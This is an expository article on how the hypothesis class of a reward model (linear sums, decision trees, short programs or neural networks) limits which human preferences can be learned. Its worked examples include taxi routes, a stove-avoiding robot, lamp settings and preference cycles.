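# How the hypothesis class of a reward model limits which human preferences can be learned

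## Reward models and the choice of a hypothesis class

A reward model is a function that assigns a number to an outcome, such as a robot's path across a kitchen, a taxi route or a chatbot's reply. Its builders fit it to human judgements so that the number rises with how much people prefer the outcome. Reward models are useful where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write down a rule for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. They fitted a neural network to the answers and trained simulated robots to raise the network's output. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach one robot a backflip. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a common step in training chatbots.

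Before fitting a reward model, the designer must choose what kind of function it may be, such as a weighted sum, a decision tree, a short program or a neural network. The hypothesis class is the set of functions the fitting procedure can choose from. If no function in this set matches people's preferences, asking them more questions will not remove the mismatch, because the procedure can at best return the closest function in the set.

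### From comparisons to a reward

Take a taxi service that must choose between routes. The computer receives each route as a short list of measured properties, or features. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use trip duration and trip cost among their driving features, and those two will do here. Suppose the reward is

r = −0.2 × minutes − 0.2 × dollars

Route A takes 20 minutes and costs 15 dollars, so its reward is −4 − 3 = −7. Route B takes 30 minutes and costs 10 dollars, so its reward is −6 − 2 = −8. Route A's reward is higher by 1.

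No passenger could report these numbers. Passengers can say which route they would rather take, so the designer needs a bridge from rewards to choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

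Fitting runs the formula backwards. The designer has the choices and looks for the rewards that make them most probable. For each comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the passenger takes route A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the passenger takes route B, it is −log 0.27, about 1.31. Suppose 100 passengers face the same pair and 73 choose A. A reward difference of 1 gives a total loss of about 58. A difference of 3 gives about 86, because the prediction is overconfident and the 27 passengers who chose B add much more to the loss. The total is lowest when the predicted share matches the observed one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Since only differences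 matter, adding 100 to every reward does not change the predictions, and a raw score has no meaning by itself.

Reward models for language models use the same loss. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. An annotator picks a reply that names Rayleigh scattering over one that trails off into "basically just physics". The reward model is itself a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number, and training pushes the number for the chosen reply above the number for the rejected one. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

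Developers then use the fitted reward in one of two ways. They can use it to select outputs, for example by having a chatbot draft several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one as training material. They can also use it for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the policy (the system that picks actions or writes replies) to raise its average reward. For chatbots, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

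### The four classes

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) describes reward learning as approximating a person's hidden reward "within some learnable function class". The discussion below focuses on four such classes.

| Class | Example for a taxi route |
|---|---|
| Linear reward | −0.2 × minutes − 0.2 × dollars |
| Reward tree | Over 30 minutes? If yes, −8. If no, over 20 dollars? If yes, −6; if no, −3. |
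| Program reward | `if to_airport: return -2*minutes - dollars, else: return -minutes - 2*dollars` |
| Neural network | Minutes, dollars and other inputs pass through layers of adjustable weights that end in one number. |

A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, with fixed weights. It is the oldest of the four classes in this field and still in everyday use. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that choose which comparisons to ask about, both use it to learn from questions of the form "do you prefer trajectory A or B?" *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats it as the standard tractable baseline. A slightly larger class, the additive reward, replaces each weight with a curve, so the thirtieth minute may count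 for more than the tenth, but each feature still contributes separately to the total.

A reward tree sorts outcomes by yes-or-no tests and gives one value to each end point, or leaf. Bewley and colleagues propose it as a compromise between linear models, which they consider very limited, and deep networks, which people cannot read. Their trees have about 20 leaves.

Program rewards have spread because language models can now write them. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) lists several systems, including Text2Reward and Eureka, that turn a task description into executable reward code. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model instead writes and refines Python rewards to match an expert's demonstrations, so the method is related to comparison-based learning but is not an example of it.

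A linear reward model is linear in a given list of features. Shi and Knox defend linear rewards partly by arguing that a designer can build any curve or combination into the features, for instance by adding "minutes multiplied by lateness" to the list. That works if the designer knows which combinations matter. A language-model reward model also ends in a linear layer, but the network learns the features that feed into that layer, so the hypothesis class as a whole is far from linear.

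### Interaction and context dependence

Many people like milk in tea, and many like lemon in tea. Together they curdle. Give plain tea a reward of 0, tea with milk 1, tea with lemon 1, and tea with both −3. An additive reward that fits the first three cups must give the last one 2, since it adds the value of milk to the value of lemon. This is a feature interaction: the effect of one feature on preference depends on the value of another. For two yes-or-no features a and b, an additive reward is exact only if

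r(a and b) − r(b) = r(a) − r(neither)

so that adding a is worth the same with b as without it. In the tea example the left side is −4 and the right side is 1. An additive reward gets even the ranking wrong here, because milk improves one cup and ruins the other. Some interactions are milder and change only the size of an effect, in which case an additive reward may still rank the options correctly while it misjudges how strongly people prefer one to another.

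A preference is context-dependent when how much a feature matters, or in which direction, changes with the situation, the prompt or the person. A passenger on the way to the airport cares a great deal about a ten-minute difference in travel time, but on a Sunday outing the same passenger may care mostly about the fare. When the model's inputs include the context, this dependence is an interaction between context and feature.

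Adding the context as one more feature does not let a linear reward represent preferences that depend on context. Suppose the designer adds a feature that equals 1 on airport trips and gives it a weight of 3. Both routes in the comparison lead to the airport, so both rewards rise by 3 and the difference between them stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that, for language models, any reward term that depends only on the prompt drops out of the Bradley-Terry probabilities. For context to affect a choice within one situation, it has to change the weight of something that differs between the options, which an additive reward cannot do.

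### Where the errors come from

A reward model can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its hypothesis class, and a comparison between classes means little unless the experimenter knows which reason is at work. Learning theory supplies the first distinction. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) splits the gap between a fitted function and the best possible predictor into two parts:

total gap = (fitted function − best in class) + (best in class − best possible)

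The first bracket is the estimation error, which arises because limited or noisy data do not identify the best member of the class. The second is the approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data. In reward learning, misspecification means that the true preference function lies outside the class, and the approximation error measures how much worse the best member of the class performs than the true function.

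If passengers facing the same two routes split 73 to 27, no model can predict more than 73% of their choices. A reward model that predicts 70% of choices may therefore be nearly perfect or rather poor, depending on how consistent the people are. *Statistical Learning Theory* subtracts the unavoidable error, 27% in this example, before measuring approximation error, while Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) include it in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*.

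Estimation error can occur even with a large dataset. *Asking Smarter Questions* deals with teaching data that leave some features underspecified. For example, if both routes in every pair a passenger sees have the same fare, even a thousand answers provide no information about the weight on fares, although the right weight is in the class. Estimating that weight requires questions that compare routes with different fares.

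Misspecification also occurs when a preference lies outside the hypothesis class because it depends on a feature the model lacks. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a household robot whose owner wants it to carry cups close to the table, but whose features do not include distance to the table. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network over the same features would not fix this, because every function of those features gives identical rewards to two paths with identical feature values. The same problem arises when a preference depends on context that the designer never recorded.

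The last source of error is a wrong model of how people choose between two clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that they compare the sums of the rewards in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a case where this looks implausible. One clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall it has not yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but most viewers would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. In their tests, the regret model predicted people's choices better than the sum model did, and the rewards learned with it led to behaviour that matched human preferences more closely.

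People's answers can also change while the reward behind them stays the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) gave participants extra information, trained them, or reworded the question, and each kind of intervention brought answers significantly closer to at least one assumed model of how people answer. Their paper, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, adds that most chatbot training concerns single replies, where the difference between summed reward and regret effectively disappears. Framing still affects answers about single replies. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists dependence on context and framing among the reasons a single score represents human preferences badly.

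These errors can be hard to tell apart. A passenger might make equally many airport trips and Sunday trips, always taking the fast route to the airport and the cheap route on Sundays. A reward model that ignores the occasion fits these choices best by giving both routes the same reward, so it predicts each with 50% probability. It would fit a passenger who chose by tossing a coin equally well. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate how well its hypotheses explain the person's input, and treat a poor fit by all of them as a warning that the class is wrong. They acknowledge that the method can still mistake misspecification for slight noise, especially when the class is rich enough to explain each input separately.

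### Why designers restrict the class

Despite these risks, the largest available class is not always the best choice, as Dziugaite and colleagues explain. They treat a demand for interpretability as a rule that the learner may choose only functions that people judge interpretable. This smaller class can never have a lower approximation error than the full class, but it can have a lower estimation error because it contains fewer functions that could fit the noise. With few comparisons, the reduction in estimation error may exceed any increase in approximation error, and the interpretable model then predicts better. With far more data than the larger class needs, that reduction shrinks to almost nothing, and any difference in approximation error determines which model predicts better. Their analysis concerns binary classification, which includes predicting which of two options a person will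 choose.

The saving in questions can be large for linear rewards. In Shi and Knox's method, each answer rules out one side of a plane through the space of possible weights, and the next question is chosen to try to cut the remaining region in half. With n features, the number of questions grows as n log κ, where κ rises with the precision the designer wants, so doubling the precision adds only a modest number of questions. Cutting the space with planes in this way depends on the reward being linear in its weights.

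The other reasons are readability and ease of checking. Bewley and colleagues point out that a learned reward both describes what people prefer and sets the trained system's goal, so a person who can read the reward can inspect the goal before any system optimises it. An engineer can also test a short program line by line, or change one threshold without retraining the rest. The survey of robotic rewards describes code as relatively easy to interpret and modify, but warns that it can be precise and still misaligned when the available variables omit something important in the task.

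Readable classes can also be hard to search. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a logical rule made of three alternatives, each a list of conditions. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find a good rule in that compact form, but one can find an equivalent rule in a much longer form that few people would want to read. Bewley and colleagues face a similar difficulty with trees, whose yes-or-no tests rule out the gradient methods used to train neural networks, so they build their trees one greedy split at a time.

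## What linear rewards, trees and short programs can represent

### When preferences add up

An additive reward fits only people whose liking for one feature does not depend on the others. Economists call the main condition for this preferential independence. For example, a passenger who compares taxi rides by time, price and whether the car is clean might pay five dollars to save ten minutes when the car is dirty. Time and price are preferentially independent of cleanliness if the passenger would make all the same trades between them when the car is clean. Engel and Wellman (2014), in *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence*, call preferences mutually preferentially independent when every group of features is preferentially independent of the rest.

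Any additive reward has this property, because the clean car adds the same amount to both routes and cancels. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved a converse in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. If a person's preferences have mutual preferential independence and meet some further conditions, an additive function reproduces their ranking, and the function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) lists the further conditions: the person can rank all outcomes consistently, small changes in an outcome never cause a jump in the ranking, and at least three features matter.

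With only two features, the condition is too weak. Luce and Tukey's 1964 version of the theory adds a requirement called double cancellation. Here (a, y) means an outcome with level a of the first feature and level y of the second. If a person ranks (a, y) at least as high as (b, x), and (b, z) at least as high as (c, y), then they must rank (a, z) at least as high as (c, x). Any additive reward meets this requirement, because the terms for b and y cancel when the first two inequalities are added. When features take only a few values, as with yes-or-no features, the ranking may also have to satisfy longer conditions of the same kind.

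Engel and Wellman write that the full condition for an additive reward "rarely holds in practice". Their example is a company buying hard drives, which may care more about access time when the drive holds more data. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) treats a much weaker condition as normal, namely that the better level of each feature is the same whatever the other features are. Both claims can be right, because a faster drive is better at any capacity, but the price worth paying for speed may rise with capacity, and that alone rules out an additive reward. The 2016 paper also cites a familiar exception to the weaker condition, in which a diner's preference for red or white wine depends on the main course.

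Debreu's theorem concerns rankings, but a reward model has to get more than the ranking right. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives also covers strength of preference, using questions about gambles. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) draws on it for an example about health and wealth. A person assigns 5 to having both, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. An additive function can reproduce this ranking, for instance with 3, 2, 1 and 0. But suppose the person compares two gambles. The first makes all four outcomes equally likely and is worth 2 on average. The second gives both goods or neither, at even odds, and is worth 2.5. Each gamble offers a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so an additive function must value them equally, even though this person prefers the second.

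Reward learning uses choice frequencies instead of the gambles to measure differences in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person in this example would choose health and wealth over wealth alone 98% of the time (a reward difference of 4), and health alone over neither 88% of the time (a difference of 2). An additive reward must give both pairs the same probability.

### Sums over small groups of features

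The mathematician Peter Fishburn proposed a relaxation in 1967, which later authors named generalised additive independence. The reward is still a sum, but each term may depend on a small group of features, and the groups may overlap:

r(minutes, dollars, clean) = r₁(minutes, clean) + r₂(dollars)

Here an extra minute may lower the reward more in a dirty car, while the fare has the same effect whatever the trip length or cleanliness. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) states Fishburn's exact condition. The person must be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to every combination of values within each group. In the taxi example, the gambles may differ in how often high fares coincide with dirty cars, but not in how often long trips coincide with dirty cars.

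This form can represent anything from a plain weighted sum to a function with no structure, since a single group containing all the features can hold any function, as *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012) notes. It is useful only if the groups are small. With ten yes-or-no features, a linear reward needs ten weights. Allowing every pair to interact adds 45 numbers, and allowing every triple adds another 120. An unrestricted reward needs 1,023, one for each of the 1,024 outcomes except a reference outcome fixed at zero.

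Engel and Wellman used simulated auctions to measure how much value is lost when preferences are treated as additive. They generated random preferences with interactions, fitted additive approximations to them, and ran the same kind of auction with each version. In most conditions, the auctions that used the full preferences produced significantly more total value for buyers and sellers. The interactions were built into the simulated preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how often real preferences have them.

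Overlapping groups also make a reward harder to interpret. Braziunas and Boutilier consider a reward u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃), where x₂ appears in both terms. Suppose the first term gives 10 to one level of x₂ and 5 to another. Subtracting 5 at the first level and adding 5 at the second reverses their order, and opposite changes in the second term leave every total unchanged. Someone who read only the first term would draw opposite conclusions from two versions of the same reward.

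### Main effects and interactions

Statisticians remove this ambiguity with a decomposition called the functional ANOVA (for analysis of variance). It writes any function of several features as

r = average + main effects of single features + interactions of pairs + interactions of triples + …

and gives each term only what the smaller terms cannot account for. Everything up to the main effects is the additive reward with the smallest squared error, at least when the features vary independently. The remainder is what an additive reward loses.

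A kitchen robot provides a small example. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, describe a robot that may pass freely over a stove when it is off but should keep its distance as the stove heats up. Reduce this to two yes-or-no features, near and hot, and let the reward be −4 if the robot is near a hot stove and 0 otherwise. If the four cases are equally common, the average reward is −1. The two near cases average −2 and the two far cases average 0, so being near lowers the reward by 1 from the overall average and being far raises it by 1. Heat has the same effect. Adding these up gives the best additive fit:

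| | Far, cold | Near, cold | Far, hot | Near, hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Best additive reward | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Remainder (interaction) | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The additive reward is wrong by 1 point in every case, and this error accounts for a third of the variance in the true reward. It subtracts 2 points whenever the robot is near the stove, when it should subtract 0 if the stove is cold and 4 if it is hot. If the time penalty for a detour is 1 point, the robot will unnecessarily take the detour around a cold stove. With a penalty of 3 points, it will go past a hot stove rather than take the detour.

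The stove rule is an "and" rule: the penalty applies if the robot is near and the stove is hot. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that "and" rules and "or" rules leave the same form of interaction once the main effects are removed. In both, the interaction has one sign when exactly one condition holds and the opposite sign otherwise. The paper also shows that the division between main effects and interaction depends on which cases are common. If the rule stays the same but the stove is hot only a tenth of the time and the robot is near it half the time, the best additive penalty for nearness falls from 2 to 0.4, and the interaction rises from a third of the variance to almost half.

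An additive reward captures none of a preference that context completely reverses. Suppose someone wants a lamp on while reading and off while sleeping. The right setting has a reward of 1, the wrong one has a reward of −1, and all four cases are equally common. The average reward is 0 whether the lamp is on or off, and whether the person is reading or sleeping. There are no main effects, so the best additive reward is a constant 0. It predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either setting, as with the passenger who took the fast route to the airport and the cheap one on Sundays.

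Adding the feature "near and hot" would make the stove reward linear, with one weight of −4, but the designer has to foresee the interaction. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tried to learn the missing feature instead. They asked 15 licensed drivers to compare simulated driving manoeuvres. Their basic reward was a weighted sum of four hand-written features: keeping to the lane, keeping speed, heading, and avoiding the other car. They added one feature computed by a small neural network, which they trained on each driver's answers. The extra feature improved predictions on 75 new comparisons for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the original features already predicted best. The network could learn curved effects of single features as well as interactions, so some of the gain may come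 from those curved effects.

Some preferences may not be reducible to preferences about individual features. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use a linear reward in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* to learn which mushrooms a forager wants. They acknowledge, however, that a person may prefer a football to a basketball without having any separate preference about bounciness, colour or size.

### Trees

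A tree can represent the stove preference with three leaves. The reward is 0 if the stove is cold, 0 if it is hot and the robot is far away, and −4 if it is hot and the robot is near. The lamp takes four leaves, one for each case. Trees suit conditional rules because each test applies only within its own branch, so a feature can affect the reward in one context and not in another.

Trees need many leaves to represent sums exactly. For example, a reward might add up ten yes-or-no features, each with a nonzero weight. If a branch of the tree skips one feature, its leaf contains two outcomes that differ only in that feature. Their true rewards differ, but the leaf gives both the same value. Every branch of an exact tree must therefore test all ten features, so the tree has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, while a linear reward needs only ten weights. This is true even when all the weights equal 1 and the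 total can take only eleven values.

A smaller tree can approximate the sum, but it does so badly when many features matter about equally. With ten equal weights and independent, evenly split features, each test along a branch removes a tenth of the original variance. A tree with 20 leaves, the size that Bewley and colleagues used, averages at most 4.25 tests per outcome, so it accounts for at most 42.5% of the variance. If each weight is instead half the one before, a tree with 16 leaves that tests the four heaviest features accounts for over 99%. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) reports experiments in which trees did worst on the task whose true reward was linear.

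A similar problem arises when the reward changes steadily with a single feature, because a tree can only approximate a slope with steps. Suppose each minute in a taxi lowers the reward by 0.2 points, and a tree divides trips of up to an hour into four leaves of 15 minutes each. The predicted reward then drops by 3 points from one leaf to the next. Trips of 31 and 44 minutes fall in the same leaf, so the tree predicts that passengers will choose each half the time, when 93% would take the shorter one. For trips of 29 and 31 minutes, it predicts that 95% will take the shorter one, when only 60% would. Eight leaves would halve the largest error in the reward from 1.5 points to 0.75. But a tree that divided each of ten features into four steps would need more than a million leaves to cover every combination.

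Large trees also need a lot of data. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, studied trees that predict a number by averaging the training examples in each leaf. They proved that when the true function is a sum of s smooth curves, the squared error of such a tree can fall no faster than n^(−2/(s+2)), where n is the number of examples. Methods designed for additive functions can achieve a rate of n^(−2/3). With ten curves, halving the error therefore takes about 64 times as much data for the tree and about three times as much for the additive method. The bound holds even if someone who knows the true function chooses the splits. Each leaf's prediction uses only the examples in that leaf, so how much ten extra minutes lower the reward must be estimated separately in every leaf.

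A tree's depth also limits the interactions it can represent. A leaf reached after d tests is a product of d yes-or-no conditions, and a tree of depth d is a sum of such leaves, so each interaction can involve at most d features. If a third condition, such as whether the owner is at home, reversed the lamp preference again, no tree of depth two could do better than predicting the average.

Adding trees together relaxes the limits on size. A sum of one-test trees is an additive reward made of step functions, and a sum of depth-two trees can include any number of two-feature interactions. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) rewrites such sums as main effects and interactions, which a person can inspect as line plots and heat maps. The result is closer to Fishburn's sum over small groups than to a single tree, and there is no longer a single path of tests that explains each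 value.

### Rules that greedy trees miss

The four-leaf lamp tree exists, but CART, the standard algorithm for growing trees, may not find it. CART chooses splits greedily, one at a time, each time trying every feature and keeping the split that most reduces the variation within the two halves. In the lamp example, splitting on the lamp, reading or sleeping leaves an average of 0 in both halves, so none of these splits reduces the variation. If the data also include irrelevant features, one of them will probably look slightly more useful by chance in a finite sample. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) proves that a greedy depth-two tree will almost always misclassify some points in a dataset of this kind, but that the same algorithm makes no errors if it is forced to start with the right split.

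Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, worked out which rules cause this failure. They consider d independent, evenly split yes-or-no features, only a few of which matter, and code each as −1 or +1. Any function of these features is a sum of products of them, and the lamp rule is the single product x₁x₂. Roughly speaking, greedy growth can succeed if the products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new feature. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets this condition, because the first two terms lead the algorithm to split on x₁ and x₂, after which it can detect the effect of x₃. The lamp rule fails because its only term introduces two features at once, and splitting on either one doesn't improve the fit until the tree has split on the other.

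To learn a rule that fails the test, a greedy tree needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. For a rule that passes, a number proportional to the logarithm of d is enough, barring coincidences in the weights. An algorithm that found the best possible tree would need only that many for either kind of rule. Rules that barely pass also require more data. If x₁ in the example above has a small weight α, the number of examples required grows at least as fast as 1/α² as α shrinks.

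The stove rule passes the test because, in the same coding, it equals −1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₁x₂, so nearness and heat each have a main effect that a greedy algorithm can detect. Uneven data can also help. If the lamp's owner is reading in 60% of cases, the average reward is 0.2 with the lamp on and −0.2 with it off, a difference the algorithm can detect. Greedy growth is therefore most likely to miss an interaction when the data are balanced and one feature fully reverses the effect of the other.

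In all these failures, the class contains a suitable tree, but the search does not find it. Searching further ahead solves small cases. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) presents a method that evaluates splits at more than one level together and is guaranteed to find a perfect tree for an either-or rule. This takes more computation because the number of combinations grows quickly with the depth of the search. If a reward tree misses an interaction, an experimenter should therefore check how the tree was grown before concluding that the class is too limited.

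### Short programs

A program can be short even when the equivalent tree and sum are both large. Programs can loop, count, multiply and compare, so they can express both sums and rules with exceptions compactly. The last row of the table below extends the lamp's either-or pattern to ten features.

| True reward | Best additive reward | Exact tree | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 near a hot stove, otherwise 0 | Wrong by 1 in every case | 3 leaves | `-4 * (near and hot)` |
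| 1 if the lamp suits the activity, otherwise −1 | Constant | 4 leaves | `1 if lamp == reading else -1` |
| Weighted sum of ten yes-or-no features | Exact, with ten weights | 1,024 leaves | One line and ten weights |
| 1 if an even number of the ten features are present, otherwise −1 | Constant | 1,024 leaves | `1 - 2 * (sum(f) % 2)` |

A program of unlimited length can represent any reward over a finite set of outcomes by listing the reward for each one. Requiring the program to be short excludes some rewards, as a counting argument shows. There are 20!, or about 2.43 × 10¹⁸, ways to rank 20 outcomes without ties. A program is a string of bits, and in a fixed language each string produces at most one ranking. Only 2⁶¹ − 1 strings, or about 2.31 × 10¹⁸, are shorter than 61 bits, so in any binary language some ranking of 20 outcomes needs a program of at least 61 bits. Fewer than one in a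 thousand rankings has a program of 50 bits or less.

Sixty-one bits is only about eight typed characters, so this is hardly a practical obstacle for 20 outcomes, but the number of bits grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 outcomes, and at least one ranking of those needs nearly 8,800 bits, or about 1,100 characters. Twenty features give over a million outcomes, and at least one ranking of those needs more than two megabytes.

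The argument shows that hard rankings exist, but not that people have them. People's rankings are far from random. A passenger who prefers a 20-minute trip to a 30-minute one will almost certainly also prefer a 21-minute trip to a 31-minute one, and a short program exploits regularities like this.

Program length also depends on the language's primitives, the operations it provides. A language with a built-in command for one particular ranking can express it in a single bit. Translating from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator, but that amount can easily exceed 61 bits, so the bound can't be used to tell which small rankings are complicated. For robots, a program can refer to "distance to the stove" in a few characters only because someone has already written the code that measures it. Similarly, a chatbot reward could be `politeness(reply)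 + accuracy(reply)`, with a language model supplying both scores. This line is short and readable because it leaves nearly everything that matters to the two functions, which are long and hard to read.

### The complexity of value

Some writers on AI risk, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky, believe that no short program could capture everything people care about. This view, called the complexity of value thesis, is usually stated as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reproduces them. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* adds that leaving out a single value could ruin the result. For example, a powerful system that pursued everything people want except novelty might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

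The counting argument gives this thesis little support, since it applies equally to simple values. The main evidence is that every short list of values so far has had convincing counterexamples. Hedonists reject that evidence because they hold that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, and that other values are means to pleasure or mistakes. Even if they are right, Python has no built-in test for pleasure, and a program that detected it in any possible mind might be very long.

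Another objection is that if people learn most of their values, a fairly compact description of the learning process might generate all the complexity. The human genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and only part of it affects the brain. A program that described the learning process would be shorter but still unreadable, because finding out what it rewards would require simulating an upbringing. A program that refers to "whatever this person would approve of after reflection" has the same problem, and it is short only in a language that already has a way to compute what the person would approve of.

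The most practical objection is that few reward models have to represent all human values. A taxi service needs to rank routes, and omitting novelty from its reward will do no harm. The thesis matters more for a general assistant, or for any system that can bring about outcomes its designers never compared. For those systems, it casts doubt on whether a reward can be short, readable and complete without relying on some large, unreadable primitive, but not on whether a network could learn the values.

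### What a misspecified fit converges to

The additive stove reward above minimised squared error over four equally common cases. Training a reward model instead maximises the probability of the observed choices. This difference matters little if the class contains the true reward, because with enough varied comparisons the fit converges to the true reward up to a constant. Otherwise, the fit still converges, but the limit depends on which comparisons the designer collected.

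Let q(A, B) be the share of comparisons that involve the pair A and B, let p be the true probability that people choose A, and let p̂ be the model's prediction. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood minimises the average over q of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to p̂, a measure of how badly the predictions miss the true probabilities. Pairs that the designer never asks about have no influence. For a linear reward with features φ, setting the derivative to zero gives

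Σ q(A, B) × (p − p̂) × (φ(A) − φ(B)) = 0

The errors (p − p̂) need not vanish. They only have to cancel, feature by feature, when weighted by how often each comparison occurs.

Return to the stove, and suppose that every question compares a position near the stove with one farther away, at the same temperature. When the stove is cold, people choose the near position 50% of the time. When it is hot, they choose it 1.8% of the time, because the reward difference is −4. An additive reward has a single weight for nearness and must give one prediction for both. The equation makes that prediction equal to the overall share of near choices:

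| Share of questions with a hot stove | Near position chosen | Fitted weight on nearness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | −0.19 |
| 50% | 26% | −1.05 |
| 90% | 7% | −2.65 |

The same preferences yield a penalty that varies by a factor of almost 14. Even with equal numbers of hot and cold stoves, the weight is about half the −2 of the least-squares fit. If the designer asks about all six pairs of the four cases equally often, including pairs that compare a hot stove with a cold one, the weight is −1.22. A model with the additional feature "near and hot" would converge to 0 for a cold stove and −4 for a hot one under all of these mixtures.

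Choosing questions adaptively makes q harder to know. Katz and colleagues generated each driver's training questions from that driver's earlier answers, so every participant saw a different set, and they had to write a separate standard set to compare the models fairly. If the reward is misspecified, two people with identical preferences could end up with different fitted rewards because chance differences in their early answers led to different questions. A designer who knows how often each situation will occur in use can reweight the comparisons to match, but this only gives the best compromise for that expected mixture.

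In the lamp example, even the direction of the learned preference depends on which situations are sampled. If 80% of the comparisons come from evenings when the owner is reading, the fitted weight on having the lamp on is +0.99, and the model predicts that the owner will choose to have it on 73% of the time, whether awake or asleep. The true figure for a sleeping owner is 12%. If 80% of the comparisons come from nights when the owner is asleep, the weight is −0.99, and the model predicts that the owner will usually choose to have the lamp off, even when reading.

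## Limits that remain whatever function class is chosen

A neural network that takes both the lamp and the owner's activity as inputs can learn the right setting for each activity from either set of comparisons. Some other preferences can't be learned with any function, however flexible, so when a tree or a linear reward fails on them, its form is not the cause. Sometimes the model only lacks an input, as with the robot that had no measure of distance to the table. In other cases, a single number per outcome can't express the preference, so the model needs a different kind of output.

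### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward r can match all three choices:

1. The first two choices require r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C).
2. It follows that r(A) > r(C).
3. The third choice requires r(C) > r(A), which contradicts line 2.

Adding random noise to each option's fixed score does not let a model represent cyclic majority preferences if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, as in the Bradley-Terry model. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) shows that in such models, a majority for A over B and for B over C always implies a majority for A over C.

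The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces preference cycles to different attributes deciding different comparisons. Cycles can also come from pooling the preferences of people who are each consistent. Suppose a third of passengers rank three routes A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If each pair comes up equally often, fitting a single score per route to their answers gives all three routes the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

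General preference models avoid the contradiction by giving each reply a vector instead of a number. In the simplest version, described by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, each reply gets two numbers, x and y, and the score of A against B is

s(A, B) = x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B

The logistic function turns this score into a probability. Swapping A and B changes the score's sign, so the two probabilities add up to 100%. If every vector has length 1, a reply beats any other whose vector is less than half a turn ahead of its own in a fixed direction. Three replies with vectors a third of a turn apart form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. If instead every reply has y = 1, the score reduces to x_A − x_B, which is the Bradley-Terry model. With more coordinates per vector, the score is a sum of several such scores, and 2k numbers per reply are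 enough to reproduce any set of pairwise probabilities among k replies.

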